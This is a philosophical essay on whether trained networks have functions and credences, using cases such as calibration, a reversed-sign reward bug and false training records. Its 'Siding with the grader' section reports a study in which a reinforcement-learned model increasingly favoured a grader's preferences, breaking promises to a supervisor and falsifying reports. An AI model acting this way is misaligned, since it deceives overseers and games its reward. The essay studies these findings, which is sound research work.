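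Good calibration may not require a model to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and states 60% confidence every time, its calibration error is zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a less extreme case from an actual model. Fine-tuning on calibrated examples reduced calibration error from 0.34 to 0.14 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.47 to 0.25 on unfamiliar ones. But on the unfamiliar ones, the chance that a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one fell from about 66% to 61%.

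Calibration scores also don't always show whether a model's confidence is about text or about the world. Suppose writers split 70 to 30 on each of a hundred questions, and a network gives the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the majority is right on 70 of the questions, the network will be perfectly calibrated against the true answers, even though it has learned only how writers divide. It will be underconfident by 0.3 if the majority is right on all hundred, as it is about Canberra.

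This affects how to interpret Nakkiran and colleagues' results. Their theory concerns answers drawn from the same kind of data as the training text, and their prompts began with five example questions and answers. If the example answers were correct, they were a clue that more correct answers would follow, much as a reference work is a clue that "Canberra" will follow. A model could therefore be well calibrated on such a test even if its only standard were to match the text.

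Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, quote a related warning from Stephanie Lin and her colleagues that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. For example, a model that had learned to write like a careful weather forecaster might give well-calibrated probabilities without any confidence of its own about the weather.

An etiologist would support a claim about function with the training history instead of the score. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, a confidence closer to the chance of being correct earned more reward on average, so training strengthened whatever produced it. That is good evidence that the model's stated confidence has the function of matching the chance that its answer is correct, or more exactly, the chance that its answer agrees with the answer key. If the key listed "Sydney", the model would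 earn almost the full reward for answering "Sydney" with 99% confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues call the calibration of pretrained models a byproduct because nobody trains for it explicitly. But if training removed overconfidence because doing so lowered the loss, then calibration is part of how the network came to predict well, and it could still be a function, in the etiological sense, of the parts responsible. Even then, the model would be calibrated to the answers that appear in text.

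### What follows for credences

Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to calculate a model's credences from token probabilities. We ask the model whether a proposition p is the case, such as that Canberra is the capital, and add up the probabilities it gives to all the ways of assenting, such as "yes" and "sure", to get as(p). We do the same for the ways of dissenting to get ds(p). Its credence in p is then

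cr(p) = as(p) / [as(p) + ds(p)].

For example, if a model gives a probability of 0.6 to assent, 0.2 to dissent and 0.2 to replies that avoid the question, its credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

The formula gives a number for any model, but Hofweber and colleagues think it measures strength of belief only if the model has beliefs. For a pretrained network, the number estimates how often writers who answer the question say yes. The numbers for related claims need not obey the rules of probability. Suppose 70% of writers agree that Canberra is the capital, but a confusing negative leads 50% to agree that it is not. The network's log loss is lowest if it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 for the first claim and 0.5 for the second, which add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

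The philosopher James Joyce argues that incoherent credences are a defect in a believer. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 that Canberra is the capital of Australia and a credence of 0.5 that it is not. We can measure the inaccuracy of the pair by adding the two Brier scores. If Canberra is the capital, the total is 0.34, compared with 0.32 for credences of 0.6 and 0.4. If it is not, the totals are 0.74 and 0.72. The second pair is closer to the truth either way, so anyone who aims at truth has a reason to avoid the first. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models fine-tuned for truthfulness ought to have coherent credences and that pretrained models are under no such requirement.

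Keeling and Street reject a formula of this form. They argue that "probably" and "unlikely" also express attitudes to a proposition, so it is arbitrary to count only assent and dissent. Hofweber and colleagues leave such words out because they want to check whether a model that writes "I am certain" has a high credence, and the check would be circular if those words had helped to determine the credence. But leaving them out can give absurd results. A model that gave 0.09 to "yes", 0.01 to "no" and 0.90 to "I doubt it" would count as having a credence of 0.9.

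Keeling and Street point out that the wording of a question also affects the probabilities, even when the meaning stays the same. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* gives more recent evidence of such instability. Post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. A credence in a proposition should depend on who stated it only if the speaker's identity is evidence about whether it is true.

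Two other common methods also have problems. If researchers ask a model to state its confidence, they get one random draw from several possible replies. If they ask the same question many times and count the answers, the result depends on the temperature and other settings they choose. Keeling and Street think researchers can avoid this distortion by using the training settings, but they see no established reason why the resulting frequencies should reveal credences.

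Keeling and Street also consider whether credences, or degrees of confidence, would best explain what models can do. A model that can describe a simulated space after moving through it by text commands might have credences about where things are, but it might instead rely on statistical patterns in language. Researchers can also use a model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence is true. This suggests that the model has some attitude toward propositions, but that attitude need not be belief or come in degrees. Keeling and Street conclude that it is at least plausible that language models have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

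Later work has strengthened the case for belief-like states. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for them: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use in producing the output. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against these criteria. They found that internal activity in large models distinguished true from false sentences well, and that changing this activity reliably changed what the models did. But coherence was only moderate, and credences need it more than simple beliefs do, because their numbers have to be consistent with one another.

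The Canberra case shows why it helps to look inside a model. Two networks could both give "Canberra" a probability of 0.7. One has states that register Canberra as the capital and other states that register how often writers get it wrong. The other has only learned how often each word comes next. They have identical outputs and the same log loss, 0.611. At most, the 0.7 is a credence that "Canberra" will be the next word. If the first network also has a credence that Canberra is the capital, that credence could be close to 1.

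## Cases in which intention and training give different verdicts

Theories of where functions come from often imply the same standard for a network. They all do if engineers want accurate probabilities, reuse designs that have produced accurate probabilities, and train on plenty of real text. The theories differ when training strengthens something other than what the makers wanted. This has happened in at least two documented experiments, and hypothetical cases can reveal further differences.

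### A reversed sign

Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People chose the best of four continuations, and a second network learned from their choices to predict a reward, r, for any continuation. Training raised this reward but penalised the model for drifting away from its original habits, which kept its text natural. If ρ(y) is the probability that the original model gave to a continuation y, the ideal result of this training is a model whose probabilities are proportional to

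ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty.

A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have led to gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept to natural language while training pushed it toward the text people liked least. In effect, r became −r in the formula. Suppose β is 1, and the original model writes a pleasant continuation with a reward of 2 99% of the time and an obscene one with a reward of −3 1% of the time. Correct training would reduce the obscene continuation to about one in 15,000. With the sign reversed, it would appear 60% of the time.

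"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" describes a training run in which a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was rewarded for text that raters would score low. The raters had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

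An intentionalist will say that the model was for writing happy text and failed. De Ridder's test for faulty artifacts supports this verdict, since the model would have worked without the bug. An etiologist about artifacts can agree, but on the grounds that the faulty program was an altered copy of one that rewarded happy text, and nobody kept the model for its obscenity. But someone who thinks that training confers functions has to say that the model's parts were for producing text that raters hate, and that a kind remark at the end of a passage would have been a malfunction.

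This is hard to accept, though less so if we remember that saying something has a function doesn't endorse that function. It also fits the output, which Ziegler and colleagues found remarkable for being as bad as possible and not just incoherent. A can opener with a bent blade fails haphazardly, but this model was very good at producing bad output, and its makers' intentions don't explain that.

### Records that are wrong

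Suppose the training program works perfectly but the data are false. Engineers want a network that reads a day's weather measurements and gives the probability that rain stopped the match. They train it with log loss on a club's records. The club's form has no box for fog, so umpires tick "rain" when fog stops play. On one kind of day, rain stops play 40% of the time and fog 30%, so the records show rain 70% of the time.

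The network learns to output 0.7, which gives an average loss of 0.611 on the records. The true probability, 0.4, would give 0.795. As with Canberra, further training would push a true answer back toward what people write.

Intentionalists count 0.7 as wrong because the engineers wanted to know about rain. On Millikan's theory, the network has the same function, derived from the engineers' intention. On the training view, 0.7 is exactly right and 0.4 would be a mistake, because training kept the parts of the network that matched what umpires write.

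A defender of the training view might try to avoid this result by pointing out that a thing can have a function it rarely performs. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of prey animals, which frequently react to predators that aren't there because a false alarm does less harm than a miss. But their alarm systems persisted because of the occasions when there was a predator. The network's training included no comparable occasions, because counting fog as rain never lowered the loss by being true. So the defender has to accept that the network is supposed to be accurate about the records, which seems tolerable because that is still a form of accuracy.

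Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise texts and told raters to penalise inaccuracy, but the raters seem to have checked mainly whether a summary copied the original, which is quick to do. The resulting models copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% of the time when summarising news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles.

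The researchers also judged most of the copied summaries accurate, 26 of 30 for Reddit and 29 of 30 for news. So training may have favoured copying because it kept the summaries accurate. Ziegler and colleagues consider this explanation but note that it doesn't explain why raters preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones. If the raters simply liked copying, the models' accuracy was a side effect, even though the researchers had asked for accuracy.

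### Siding with the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader often scores a model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what they want will behave the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two models apart.

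Researchers took four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They then trained copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that favours single quotation marks in code and an OpenAI leadership that favours double ones, while another copy's documents swapped these preferences. The choice of quotation marks doesn't affect how the code runs. If the first copy uses single quotation marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference rather than the leadership's.

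The documents described what each party prefers but not how models behave, so the copies couldn't just imitate an example. The parties' opposed preferences also mattered, because in early trials with only one party, models inferred that the others must want the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues made 36 copies of each version, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew between the earliest and latest versions, whichever party opposed the grader. The balance among the other three parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

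They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

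Changing what the grader supposedly rewards multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. These results are good evidence about these versions of o3, but they come from one training run, and training on the documents may have changed the copies in other ways.

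If the developers want an honest assistant, an intentionalist will count the broken promises as failures, but she will have more trouble with the late version's kept promises. When the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, the model kept its promises 91% of the time, but apparently for the same reason that it broke them in the other condition. If the developers' intentions are the only standard, the model was working well when it kept its promises.

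An etiologist about artifacts can agree with the intentionalist for now, since these versions were steps toward a product. But if developers keep reusing training recipes because the models they produce score well with graders, pleasing graders will, on the etiologist's view, become a function of the whole line of models.

On the training view, whatever reinforcement learning strengthened in both the early and late versions was strengthened because it earned reward. That alone doesn't imply that either version would side with the grader, because, as Højmark and colleagues note, a model can reliably earn reward without representing reward at all. The late version seems to have parts that respond to what the grader wants. If those parts grew because responding in that way earned reward, then responding in that way is their function, and they were working properly when the model broke its promise.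 The experiment shows what the model is disposed to do, and the rise over the course of training is some evidence of why.

### A search that nobody checks

Suppose an engineer writes a program that trains 1,000 networks with different settings, measures their log loss on a test text, installs the one with the lowest loss and deletes the others. She then leaves the company, and nobody ever examines the installed network.

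The intentionalist can say that the winning network's function is to give accurate probabilities, because the engineer wanted whichever network won to do this. People can have purposes for things they haven't seen, as when they order a kettle from a catalogue.

For the etiologist, whether the search gave the network an accuracy function depends on whether the network won because it was more accurate than the others. The case seems even easier for the etiologist because the network, like the airbag trigger in Longy's example, is there because it did well in a test, but a network can do well in a test by luck. Suppose all 1,000 networks have a true average loss of 3 nats per token, and chance moves each measured loss up or down by about 0.01. The best of them will then typically score about 2.97 by luck, so the search will not have selected it for accuracy. Nobody has checked whether the actual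 winner was more accurate than the others, though someone could find out by testing the networks on new text.

The training view avoids this difficulty. On that view, the parts of all 1,000 networks had the function of lowering the loss before the search compared them, and the winner's parts would have had that function even if another network had won.

### A network assembled by accident

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce a molecule-for-molecule copy of him, which philosophers call Swampman. In the equivalent case for a network, a failing disk happens to write a file identical to a trained network's.

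The duplicate has no makers, ancestors or training, so at first it has no function on any of the three views. On the intentionalist view, it can gain one as soon as someone uses it, just as driftwood can become a shelf. On the other two views, the duplicate's inaccurate 0.7 isn't a mistake, although the same output from the original is.

Millikan replies to the Swampman case that scientific kinds are groups whose members are alike for a good reason. Swampman resembles us only by chance, so we can learn nothing from his case about what representation is. Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, accepts this reply but thinks Swampman is still useful. Richmond argues that if Davidson were sent to one laboratory and Swampman to another, and the scientists weren't told which was which, both laboratories would explain their subject's memory and navigation equally well. The success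 of such explanations, he concludes, doesn't depend on a history of selection. He compares this thought experiment to removing part of an animal's brain to see whether the animal can still do a task.

The argument seems right for networks too. Researchers who unknowingly studied the duplicate would find the same cluster tracking grammatical subjects, and editing its activity would have the same effects. But such explanations need only role functions, which set no standard of success. So the experiment doesn't show that a standard of accuracy can exist without a history.

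According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Shea holds the milder view that Swampman's states have no settled content at first but acquire it as he learns from feedback. Swampman would begin learning within minutes, but a duplicate network with fixed weights would never learn, so it could run for years without its outputs being right or wrong.

In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John discuss a way to identify a thing's purpose without relying on its history. John suggests that we can treat a thing as having a purpose if the shortest way to describe it is as the result of optimising something. For example, saying that a network's weights come from training it to play Go is much shorter than listing them all. The accidental duplicate would pass this test, because its weights are also easiest to describe as the result of minimising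 log loss. Steve replies that knowing the laws of physics and how a rock began also lets us describe the rock more briefly, and rocks have no purpose. John would count only how much optimisation shortens the description for someone who already knows physics. That may exclude the rock, but it makes a thing's purpose depend on what the person describing it already knows.

### A predictor that only writes stories

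Suppose a studio uses a pretrained network only to write ghost stories. It doesn't matter that the stories are false, and log loss never required them to be true. If ghost stories are full of storms, a network that predicts storms in them is accurate about ghost stories.

Intention and training conflict if the studio wants surprising prose and sets the temperature to 2. This turns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 into about 0.60 and 0.40, so the studio is deliberately making the final probabilities less accurate. It may not care whether the original 0.7 was accurate either.

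For an intentionalist, the verdict depends on whose intentions count. Steve raises the same question about a hammer that someone now uses only as a doorstop. He thinks most philosophers would say there is no deep fact about whether it is still for pounding nails. An etiologist can say that the network is for accurate prediction until people start copying it because of its stories. On the training view, the parts keep their old function as long as the weights stay the same. Even after a century of using the network for ghost stories, the 0.7 would still be defective because it fails to match a frequency, although nobody would care about that frequency.

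| Case | Intentionalist | Etiologist about artifacts | Defender of training-conferred functions | Hardest to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign | The model should write happy text | The same | Its parts are for writing text that raters hate | A kind remark would be a malfunction |
| False records | 0.7 is wrong | The same, if the function derives from the makers | 0.7 is right about the records | The true probability would be a mistake |
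| Siding with the grader | Broken promises are failures | The same, unless developers reuse recipes for pleasing graders | Parts that respond to the grader may be working properly | Promises kept to please the grader are complete successes |
| Unchecked search | The winner is for accuracy | Only if it won because it was accurate | Its parts are for lowering the loss, whether or not it won | The function depends on whether the winner was lucky |
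| Accidental duplicate | No function until someone uses it | None until people copy it for what it does | None until someone trains it | Only one of two identical files can be wrong |
| Stories only | Depends on whose intentions count | Accuracy, until people copy it for its stories | Accuracy about text, while the weights last | A standard can outlive everyone's interest in it |

### Several functions at once

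A pluralist would say that most of these verdicts are compatible because a network can have several functions, each answering a different question: what its makers wanted, why people kept making networks like it, or why it has these particular weights. In the case of the club's records, the 0.7 is both a bad estimate of how often rain stops play and a good estimate of how often umpires tick "rain".

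Pluralism needs limits. In the dialogue, Ramana says the hammer always had the function of a doorstop. If every possible use counts as a function, any output will serve some function of the network, and none will be a mistake. A pluralist can avoid this by recognising only functions based on an actual purpose or history.

We can test the view by asking whether a network that gives a probability of 0.7, when the right answer is 0.4, is malfunctioning, badly designed, or working as trained. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, note that programmers typically speak of a bug when software doesn't run as they intended, and of an error when there is a more general flaw in its development. They think a chatbot's factual mistakes are usually not bugs, and that calling them errors is misleading because a system built to find general patterns is bound to get some things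 wrong. They prefer to call them "issues". This is reasonable as a warning to users, but engineers can't use it to work out what to fix.

An engineer can find out more by running the same input through an intact copy of the network. If the copy gives 0.4, her file is corrupted and the network is malfunctioning on any of the three theories. If the copy also gives 0.7, she can look at the training data. If "rain" is the recorded answer seven times in ten, the network is working as trained, and she needs better data. If it is the recorded answer only four times in ten, training didn't fit the network to the data, perhaps because the network was too small, and the design is bad if the team could have done better.

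More than one of these descriptions can be true of the same case. When the sign was reversed, the training program had a bug, but the model worked as trained. Pluralism helps here because engineers who accept both descriptions can see that they should fix the program and train again, rather than look for damage in the model.

Pluralism also shows where the case for deployment functions in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* falls short. A researcher who wants to predict whether a model will keep its promises under a different grader needs to know what training strengthened, which she can't learn from the purposes of the model's users.

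Other questions require a single answer. Suppose a club buys the rain network under a warranty against malfunction, and the seller refuses a refund because the network works as trained. The club can fairly reply that the seller sold it as a rain predictor. The makers' stated purpose should decide this dispute, because warranties exist to protect people who rely on what sellers tell them. The pluralist can reach the same verdict, but only by considering the purpose of warranties.

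Pluralism is less helpful about what the 0.7 represents. If a state's function determines its content, a network with two functions may have a state with two contents, one about the cause of the cancellation and the other about the entry on the form. The pluralist can accept both and say that the state is inaccurate about the one and accurate about the other. But someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella or a fog lamp has to choose one reading. If the pluralist says that the state really represents only one of them, she needs a reason to prefer the makers' purpose or the training history, which is what the intentionalist and the defender of training-conferred functions already disagreed about.
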